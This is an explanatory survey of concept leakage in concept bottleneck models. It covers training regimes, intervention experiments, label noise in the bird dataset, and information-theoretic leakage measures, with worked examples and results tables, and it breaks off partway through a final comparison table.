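# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models and the formal use of named variables

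## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what are its named variables for?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first scores a fixed list of concepts that people have named in advance, then computes its answer from those scores. For example, a driving CBM computes one number from each camera frame for each concept, such as "red light", "stop sign" or "obstacle". A second, smaller part of the model, called the head, takes these scores as input and outputs whether to brake.

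To guarantee that a car brakes for obstacles, an engineer needs a rule like "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes", but nobody knows how to write "there is an obstacle" as a condition on pixels. The model's "obstacle" variable seems to offer a way to express that condition, and a computer could then check whether the head follows the rule in every possible case. Whether such a proof applies to actual obstacles, or only to a variable with that name, depends on what information the variable encodes.

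*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a real dataset of this kind with 22,924 five-second clips of crowded street scenes. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and which of 21 reasons applied. The reasons for stopping include "Obstacle: person" and "Obstacle: rider". The paper's own network predicted actions and reasons side by side, so it was not a CBM, but Sawada and Nakamura (2022) trained CBMs on BDD-OIA in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives a stopping rule over the named variables, under which the car must stop if and only if there is a red light, a traffic sign that requires a stop, or something in the way.

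### Two functions and three ways to train them

Let the input be x, the list of k true concept values be c, and the label be y. The concept predictor g maps x to k concept scores, the head f maps the scores to a label, and the model's prediction is f(g(x)). The head gets information about the input only through the k scores, which is why the design is called a bottleneck.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Its method takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label. People have to supply concept labels for the training data, but the trained model needs only the image. Some systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, later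 overtook them in accuracy.

Training involves two losses. L_C measures how far the concept scores are from the true concepts, and L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them, each summed over the training examples:

| Training | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
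| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the head learns from true concept values and receives g's predicted scores only after training. In sequential training, the head learns from g's outputs, including its errors. Only in joint training does the label loss also update g, changing the scores themselves. The concept-supervision weight λ controls how strongly the label loss influences these scores. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network trained without concept supervision, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential model.

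The scores can be logits, probabilities or binary values. For a yes-or-no concept, g's raw output is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns a logit into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and 4 becomes 0.98. Rounding the probability at 0.5 gives a binary value.

A head that reads hard concepts receives only 0 or 1, so logits of 2 and 4 both become 1. With soft concepts, the head receives the real-valued scores, here probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, and can use the difference between them. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) points out that rounding discards the concept predictor's uncertainty, which can matter to the decision when a score is as doubtful as 0.55. Some papers use these terms more narrowly. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*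 (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a "hard CBM" is an independently trained model with binary scores, while "soft" and "logit" CBMs are jointly trained models whose heads read probabilities and logits respectively.

### Changing a score by hand

The distinctive feature of a CBM in use is intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept score and the head recomputes the label. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a bird. The concept predictor scores every concept but misses the stripes on the bird's chest, so it marks "striped chest" as absent. The head uses these scores and names the wrong species. A person sees the stripes in the photograph and switches "striped chest" on, leaving the other scores alone. The head then runs again on the edited scores, without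 going back to the photograph, and outputs the right species.

The edit is easy with probabilities, since the person writes 1 or 0. A logit has no value that stands for "true", so on the bird task Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data when the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile when it was absent.

An intervention changes a variable inside the model, not the world. Correcting a wrong "swelling" score can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, because the head relies on the correlation between them.

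CBMs are meant to offer two properties, which Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) call interpretability and intervenability in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. A person can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it, and can correct the decision by correcting those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks that describing interventions as corrections understates their use, because they also let people give hints. For example, a radiologist who already knows that an X-ray shows bone spurs can tell the model before it processes the image.

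Both promises require the score to represent the concept it is named after. If the head has learned to treat the "striped chest" score as evidence of something other than stripes, a person who inspects the chest and corrects the score gives the head a value unlike those it learned from.

Bogani and colleagues tested whether these promises help actual users in two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. Working alone they got 76% right, with the model's label they got 81%, and with the label plus the concepts they got 83%, whether or not they could edit the concepts. The differences among the three assisted groups were not statistically significant. The concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where participants who saw the concepts but could not edit them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for participants who saw only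 the label. Across both studies, the benefits appeared only when people found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts, and used the controls.

### The first results, and an early warning

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on two tasks. The first was grading knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. The concepts were ten features that radiologists score, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying a bird's species from 200 options, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts. The knee errors below are root-mean-square errors, in grades.

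| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knee task, but it lowered label accuracy on the bird task by two to seven percentage points. The joint model, the only one whose concept predictor was also trained on the label, had the smallest drop. About 3% of the concept predictions on birds were wrong across the models.

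CBMs were also more accurate when the backgrounds changed. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one type of place for each species in training and shuffling the pairings at test time. The end-to-end network's error rose to 63%, while the CBMs' error stayed between 48% and 50%. They suggest that because many species share each concept, it appears against many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any one of them.

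The intervention experiments simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the true values from the annotations. On the knee task, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, the experiments replaced whole groups of concepts at once, such as all the wing colours, and it took several groups to produce a large gain. Independent models responded best on both tasks, as one would expect, since their heads had been trained on true concept values.

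When Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts in a jointly trained knee model (λ = 0.01) with the true ones, its error rose slightly, even though the head now had better information about every concept. They attributed this to the training, which had favoured the label so heavily that the concept scores were not well aligned with the true concepts. The joint bird model, also trained with λ = 0.01, did not improve under intervention either. Connecting its head to probabilities instead of logits made interventions work but raised the error without intervention from 19.9% to 22.4%. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to tell how a model will respond to correction.

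### The bird labels

Most later work on CBMs also uses these bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered them from Flickr for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, usually called CUB, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each image for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 options.

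These labels are noisy. Each came from a single worker with no particular knowledge of birds, and where one worker ticked "red" for a belly, another might tick "rufous". To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues first took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present, after the vote, in at least ten species.

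The drawback is that all images of a species now share one list of 112 labels. A bird whose tail is hidden behind a branch is still labeled with a tail pattern, and males and females get the same plumage labels even when they look nothing alike. When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions, they accounted for hidden parts by assuming the expert could not see them. The knee data don't have this problem because each X-ray has its own concept labels.

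Saralajew and colleagues later found that the species-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% when counting just the labels that workers felt sure of, so careless annotation can't explain all of the disagreement. They also point out that a model that recognises the species could get all 112 concepts right by looking them up, without examining the bird's wings or beak. A 3% concept error on CUB is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model detects the attributes it reports.

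### Measuring what a score carries

The literature uses information theory to measure how much information a score carries, which is needed to show that it carries more than its name implies. Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about B.

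In a simple version of the driving example, an obstacle and a red light are each present half of the time, independently of each other, and the car should brake if either is present. (Parisini and colleagues use the same either-or rule in a toy task.) The car should then brake in three cases out of four, and the entropy of the braking label is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼, or about 0.81 bits. If there is an obstacle, braking is certain and the remaining uncertainty is zero. If there is none, braking depends only on the light, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The two cases are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the true value of "obstacle" carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about braking.

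Suppose the model's "obstacle" score shares 0.6 bits of information with the braking label. The presence or absence of obstacles accounts for at most 0.31 of those bits. At least 0.29 must come from the red light, since nothing else in this example affects braking.

A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out something in the input that the label depends on. The input then still holds information about the label even when every concept in the set is known; in symbols, I(Y; X | C) is well above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles from a list without "scales", and argues that real datasets are usually incomplete in this way.

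*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced a popular response, the concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM learns two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The head takes as input a blend of the two, weighted by the concept score, instead of the score itself. Changing the score from 0.1 to 1 therefore replaces a mostly "absent" blend with the pure "present" vector. A vector has far more room than a single number for information that the concept's name does not mention, though the 0.6-bit "obstacle" score shows that even a single number can have enough room for it. Concept leakage occurs when a concept's representation, whether a score or a vector, contains information that the concept's true value does not.

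## How does a concept score come to carry more than its name says?

The concept loss compares each score with one true value and does not penalize any other information the score contains. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to this gap. Training pushes a concept's representation to hold all the information about the concept but does not prevent it from holding other information. They point out that, in the worst case, the representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

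A single probability has room for only a little information beyond whether the concept is present. When it is present, the concept loss is lowest at a score of exactly 1, which no finite logit can produce. Scores of 0.90 and 0.95 both count as "present", and their concept losses differ by only 0.054 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Small differences like this can carry information about where an input lies in the data, even if the concept predictor is never trained on task labels. Joint training can add more information because the task loss rewards it.

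### Distance from the boundary

A concept predictor divides the possible inputs into those with the concept and those without, and the surface between them is its decision boundary. Roughly speaking, the further an input lies from the boundary, the closer its score is to 0 or 1. The score therefore encodes how far the input is from the boundary as well as which side it is on.

Lockhart and colleagues show the effect with four clusters of points on a plane. They chose the labels so that the concept is easy to learn but useless for the task: half of the points with the concept have label 0 and half have label 1, and the same goes for the points without it. Suppose the concept predictor puts its boundary along the horizontal axis and uses a point's height as the logit. The cluster centres then get these scores:

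| Cluster centre | Concept | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 | 0.88 |

After rounding, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the head can do no better than chance. Before rounding, all four differ, so the head can find the label by checking which of four ranges a score falls in. In the actual experiment, a small neural network learned the concept, and the head gave each test point the majority label among the three training points with the nearest scores. It got 49.5% of the labels right from hard concepts and 85.6% from soft ones.

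Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues had already found the effect in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a head that predicted odd or even from their true values would be right 50% of the time.

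They trained the model sequentially, so the concept predictor was trained without the odd-or-even labels. The concept predictor and the head each had two hidden layers of 128 units. The head took only the two probabilities as input and reached 69% accuracy on the test images.

A concept predictor trained without positive examples can still produce informative scores. Lockhart and colleagues explain that it learns a boundary beyond all the data, so it classifies every input as "absent", but some inputs still lie nearer to that boundary than others. When they removed the concept from every point in a version of their cluster task, the head predicted 98.1% of the labels correctly from soft concepts and 47.4% from hard ones.

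To find out what information the digit scores contained, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most. An image's position along this direction alone predicts whether its digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Both scores roughly tracked this position, with correlations of −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5". The negative signs don't matter because a head can learn to invert a score.

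Two other groups got similar results. Lockhart and colleagues measured 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones in their own version of the test. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) instead trained the concept predictor only on 4s and 5s and tested it on all the other digits. Their CBM reached about 64%, so the effect doesn't depend on having a concept with no examples.

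Marconato and colleagues see this as a problem of unfamiliar inputs, since a CBM cannot flag an image unlike those it trained on. They also argue that more concept supervision can make the problem worse, because scores that better capture the concepts that varied in training also carry more information about anything correlated with those concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concepts with no meaning can also leak information about odd and even, so "is a 4" does not leak it only because 4 is an even number. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random flat surfaces through the space of pixel values, and labelled each image by which side it fell on. A head predicted odd or even with 59% accuracy from the soft scores for one random concept. Accuracy rose to 72% with two random concepts, 83% with ten and 92% with a hundred, while a network that read the pixels directly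 reached 99%.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical counterpart to this result. Suppose a flat surface can separate the classes in a d-dimensional representation of the images. If the model replaces that representation with scores for random concepts, the classes stay separable with high probability once the number of concepts is on the order of d. A long concept list can therefore preserve most of the information a network extracts from an image, whatever the concepts are called.

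The amount of leakage also depends on the design of the concept predictor. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the features predicted it with 99.3%. A head that took the predicted concepts as input reached 95.9%, even though the concept predictor picked the right concept only 87% of the time. The predictor had barely changed the layout of the data. When the researchers passed its outputs through a sigmoid, which squeezes large values together, the head's accuracy fell to 89.5%.

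They warn that even if the predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a good indicator of Parkinson's disease, tremors and the disease may not be correlated in the data, because the probability may encode other information.

The same could happen in a driving model. An "obstacle" score might be 0.02 on an empty motorway and 0.20 at a busy junction with nothing in the way. Both values round to "absent", but junctions often have traffic lights, so the head could learn to treat 0.20 as evidence for braking.

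### A hidden code

Because joint training also adjusts the concept predictor to suit the head, the two can develop a code.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But a jointly trained concept predictor can give cats a slightly higher score for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. The head can then distinguish cats from dogs by comparing the two scores.

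A small calculation shows why training favours the code. Suppose half the animals are cats and half are dogs, and a model without the code gives every animal 0.95 for both concepts. With the code, cats get 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, while dogs get 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. The loss for a present concept with score p is −ln p, and the label loss is −ln of the probability that the head assigns to the correct animal.

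Without the code, the head can do no better than give each animal a probability of 0.5. With it, the head subtracts the tail score from the fur score, which leaves +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and multiplies the result by 100. That gives a logit of 5 in favour of the correct animal, or a probability of 0.993.

| Loss per animal, in nats | Without the code | With the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
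| Concept loss | 0.103 | 0.157 | +0.054 |
| Label loss | 0.693 | 0.007 | −0.686 |

In joint training, this code lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 13. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the code adds about 0.0005 nats to the weighted concept loss and cuts the task loss by 0.686 nats.

A larger λ increases the penalty on the code, but a finer code reduces it. With scores of 0.950 and 0.949 and a multiplier of 5,000, the head produces the same logit of 5, while the concept loss rises by only 0.001 nats. That code would lower the total loss until λ reached about 650. In a real network, noise in the scores and limits on the head's weights presumably limit how fine the code can be. Parisini and colleagues later confirmed in experiments that leakage falls as λ rises but does not reach zero.

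Concept accuracy does not reveal the code, because all four scores correctly round to 1, but intervention does. Suppose a dog scores 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and the head classifies it correctly. A person sees the fur and correctly sets that score to 1, but fur minus tail is now +0.05, and the head outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.993. If the person also sets "tail" to 1, the difference disappears and the head's output is no better than a guess. A code like this would explain why the jointly trained knee model got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues gave it the true concepts.

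Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of such codes in the same knee data. They trained CBMs with one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each with a model given that concept's true value. A model that relies on the concept alone should not do much better than this comparison model. The table gives the lowest and highest root-mean-square errors in the arthritis grade across the ten concepts.

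| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept predicted the grade almost as well as one with ten, whichever concept was used and even with λ = 1. Its single score must have carried most of the information about the grade that the network could extract, whatever concept it was named after.

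Margeloiu and colleagues also estimated how much each bird concept mattered to the predicted species, and compared these estimates with those for a model given the true concepts. The R² was 0.47 for sequential models and 0.24 for joint models, where 1 is perfect agreement. They concluded that the joint model used its concepts as proxies for the label.

They thought that sequential models had no incentive to do the same, and suggested that independent training may be the only way to get the intended benefits of CBMs. The digit experiment soon showed that a sequential model can leak without any incentive. The knee results also hint at this, since the sequential model beat the true concept value for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09.

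A later experiment supports the finding about joint training. Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to a bird model, changed nothing else, and tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores alone. Joint training raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### When a concept is missing

Encoding extra information in the concept scores helps a model most when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task from three numbers, x, y and z, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The three concepts record whether each number is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are. The model receives seven features computed from the numbers, such as x + sin x and the sum of the three squares.

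They jointly trained a CBM with scores for x and y but none for z. The best possible accuracy from the true values of those two concepts is 75%. If x and y have the same sign, they determine the label. If their signs differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on the sign of z, which is equally likely to be positive or negative.

They mainly report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random example with label 1 above a random example with label 0, counting ties as half. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is 0.875 here, because a tie arises only when x and y differ in sign in both examples, which happens in a quarter of such pairs. A network they trained on the true concepts reached exactly 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. The CBM reached an AUC of 0.999.

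Both scores in the two-concept CBM still tracked their own concepts, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, where a score with no information about z would get 0.5. Even a CBM with all three concepts leaked somewhat. Each of its scores predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the three numbers were independent and each concept had its own score.

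In an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, giving the missing information its own score reduced leakage but did not end it. They added a third score without a concept label, which the model could have used for the sign of z. Across repeated runs, this score predicted the sign of z with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, which they took to mean that it did not reliably match the missing concept. That average is hard to interpret, because an unlabelled score has no fixed direction and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The two labelled scores are clearer evidence that some leakage remained, since they still predicted the sign of z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

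They also tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between the dimensions of a layer and aligns chosen dimensions with concepts. The model had to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". The model passed the method's own purity checks, but a small network could still predict any of the three concepts from any one dimension with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no".

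Whitening fails here partly because each dimension is a grid of activations, and the purity checks reduce the grid to a single number while later layers can use all of it. Two quantities can also be uncorrelated without being independent. If A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B is A², their correlation is zero, yet A determines B completely. The leak also distorted the model's explanation. The final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the task.

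### Which pixels the score depends on

Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which parts of an image a concept score depends on. They used three standard methods to make saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, for the bird concepts "wing pattern", "leg color" and "bill shape". They chose training images for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs.

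The label loss can't be the whole explanation, because independent models had the same fault. The saliency maps aren't conclusive either, since Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit CBMs.

Later tests support them, however. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) checked whether the image region used to predict each concept matches the bird part that people had marked, and most concepts in standard CBMs failed. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) masked parts of the images instead. Masking either the relevant bird part or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points in two newer kinds of concept model, one of them the CEM.

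Raman and colleagues treat a score's dependence on the wrong pixels as a separate problem from leakage, in which the score contains extra information about the label. A score can have either problem without the other.

The training data seem to be a large part of the cause. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary CBMs on images of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the deck. When the cards appeared in many combinations and each image was individually and accurately labelled, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card.

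They then restricted the data to six fixed hands, one for each class, which imitates the species-level labels of the bird data. Most concepts no longer pointed to the right card. The exceptions they name are the 4 of clubs and the 4 of spades, which each appeared in two hands. The 2 and the 4 of hearts only ever appeared together, so the model could not learn to tell them apart from the training data.

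## How is leakage measured, and what makes it grow?

Concept accuracy cannot reveal leakage, as the fur-and-tail code showed. Parisini and colleagues demonstrate this in trained models, with pairs of CBMs that are almost equally accurate but respond very differently to intervention. They trained one pair on 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. Six yes-or-no concepts, describing properties such as the floor's colour and the object's size, together determine which of 12 classes an image belongs to. The two models differed only in λ.

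| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| TabularToy, probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy, logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |

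dSprites consists of images of simple shapes, and TabularToy is a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task. Both 3dshapes models also had a perfect concept AUC, so the difference does not show up in that measure either.

The intervention score, S_int, is the difference in accuracy between two heads that are both given true concept values. The first is the model's own head, which normally uses predicted scores. The second is a new head of the same design, trained on true values. S_int is the second head's accuracy minus the first's. Gaps in the concept list or a head that is too simple should lower the accuracy of both, so the difference isolates the damage from leakage.

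On 3dshapes the new head reached an accuracy of 1.000, so an S_int of 0.674 means that the λ = 0.01 model's own head got only about 33% of the labels right from the true concepts. The same head classified every image correctly from the model's own scores, so it must have relied on information in those scores that the true values do not contain.

### Two kinds of surplus information

S_int is a single number for a whole model, so it doesn't show which concepts leak or what information they leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore define two more scores that measure the surplus information directly.

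Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more information a concept's score ĉᵢ carries about the label than the true value cᵢ does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ; y) / H(y))

Dividing by H(y) turns both terms into fractions of the label's total uncertainty. If the difference is negative, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the formula sets the result to zero.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for two concepts:

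ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

The second term matters because real concepts are often correlated, and reproducing a real correlation is not leakage. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

The driving example from the first section, in which an obstacle and a red light are independent and each present half of the time, shows how the formulas work. The true value of "obstacle" carries 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits of entropy, or 38%. Suppose a model gives these "obstacle" scores:

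| Obstacle | Red light | Brake? | "Obstacle" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.05 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.30 |
| present | absent or present | yes | 0.95 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the car should brake whenever the score is above 0.05, so the score alone determines the label. The first term of the formula is therefore 1, and the CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The "obstacle" score from the first section, which shared 0.6 bits with the label, would have a CTL of 0.36.

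Now suppose the "red light" score contains the same kind of code about obstacles. Each score takes three values with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, so its entropy is 1.5 bits, and the two scores share 1 bit of information. The true concepts share no information, so the ICL is 1/1.5, or 0.67. This redundancy can help a model, because the head can partly recover a badly predicted concept from the other concepts' scores.

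Parisini and colleagues count one model as leakier than another if both its leakage scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, their criterion does not rank the models. ICL values can also differ between papers because the calculation varies. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) subtracts the information shared by the true concepts before dividing, and divides only by the entropies of the predicted scores, which can change the result when the true concepts are correlated.

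### Estimating information from a sample

For two yes-or-no variables, one can calculate mutual information by counting how often each combination occurs. Counting does not work for real-valued scores, which may never take the same value twice. Parisini and colleagues instead use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which uses the distances between data points.

The estimator treats each example as a point with two coordinates, such as the scores for two concepts. For each of the N points, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. It then counts how many points lie within that distance along the first coordinate alone (n₁) and along the second alone (n₂). Roughly, the estimate in nats is

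I ≈ ln k + ln N − average of (ln n₁ + ln n₂)

The exact formula has the digamma function in place of the logarithm, and the two are close for large numbers.

Suppose there are 1,000 points and k = 10. If the coordinates are unrelated and the points are spread evenly over a square, a smaller square that holds 10 points covers 1% of the area. Its sides are a tenth of the full length, so about 100 points lie within range along each coordinate, and the estimate is ln 10 + ln 1,000 − 2 ln 100 = 0. If the two coordinates are always equal, only the same 10 or so points lie within range along each, and the estimate rises to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

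*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) explains that a large k can miss fine detail and underestimate the information, while a small k makes the estimate noisier. Parisini and colleagues use three neighbours. This favours fine detail, which is useful here because a leaked code may consist of very small differences between scores.

The estimates become unreliable when a concept's representation is a long vector. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves an upper bound on the estimator's bias that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the total number of coordinates in the two variables. Halving the bound takes four times as much data for two single numbers (d = 2), and 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much for a label and a 16-number concept vector (d = 17). *Using Monte Carlo Tree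 Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) notes that when the estimator was far off in its inventors' tests, its estimates were too low.

Subtracting the estimate for a true concept, which is a single number, from the estimate for a vector would mix a real difference with a difference in bias. Parisini and colleagues therefore do not compute CTL or ICL for the vectors in concept embedding models. They compare vectors of the same length across models instead.

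The size of the ICL also depends partly on the estimator, even when each score is a single real number, because the formula's denominator uses the score's entropy, which is finite only at a fixed precision.

### Older scores that use small networks

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which uses small neural networks instead of estimates of mutual information because those estimates can depend heavily on the estimator's settings. For every pair of concepts i and j, a network predicts the true value of concept j from the model's score for concept i, and the AUCs of these predictions form a table. A second table records how well the true value of concept i predicts concept j. The OIS is 2/k times the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two tables, where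 k is the number of concepts. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

They tested the OIS on two artificial sets of five concepts. In the clean set, each concept was represented by a random number between 0.95 and 1 if it was present, or between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure set, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts' values, and took the number from the matching slot. The OIS was 4.7% for the clean set and 22.6% for the impure one, while four standard measures from related research hardly changed.

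The second figure is low for a set in which every score encodes all five concepts. The true concepts in this test were mildly correlated and predicted one another with an AUC of about 0.58. Networks that decoded every slot would have reached an AUC of 1, giving an OIS of about 75%. The small networks therefore seem to have recovered only part of the information.

OIS has other faults as well:

- It includes only the listed concepts and not the label, so it cannot register leaked information about a concept that is missing from the list.
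- It counts differences in both directions, so a model that has learned its concepts badly can score as high as one that leaks.
- It requires a separate network for each pair of concepts, which means 12,432 networks for the 112 bird concepts.
- Its value changes from one evaluation to the next because the networks have to be trained again. Parisini and colleagues found that the resulting uncertainty was usually too large to tell models apart.

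For hard CBMs, which should have no leakage, CTL and ICL were close to zero in every case, but OIS was about as high as for models that leaked heavily.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a companion measure, the Niche Impurity Score (NIS), to detect information spread over several scores. For each concept, it excludes the scores whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how well a network can predict the concept from the rest. The AUC is averaged over concepts and thresholds, so 0.5 should mean no impurity. Unlike OIS, NIS doesn't correct for correlations between the true concepts, which is presumably why even the clean set scored 66%, compared with 72% for the impure set. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, NIS was high for hard CBMs and tended to fall as leakage rose. OIS and NIS are both still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*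 (2026).

### Do the scores predict failed interventions?

To compare the measures, Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs with probabilities and with logits at six to nine values of λ, five times each, and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with S_int. They used three synthetic datasets, each in one version with independent or weakly correlated concepts and another with strongly correlated ones. They also used CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, where the task is to tell benign from malignant lesions.

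| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak correlation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
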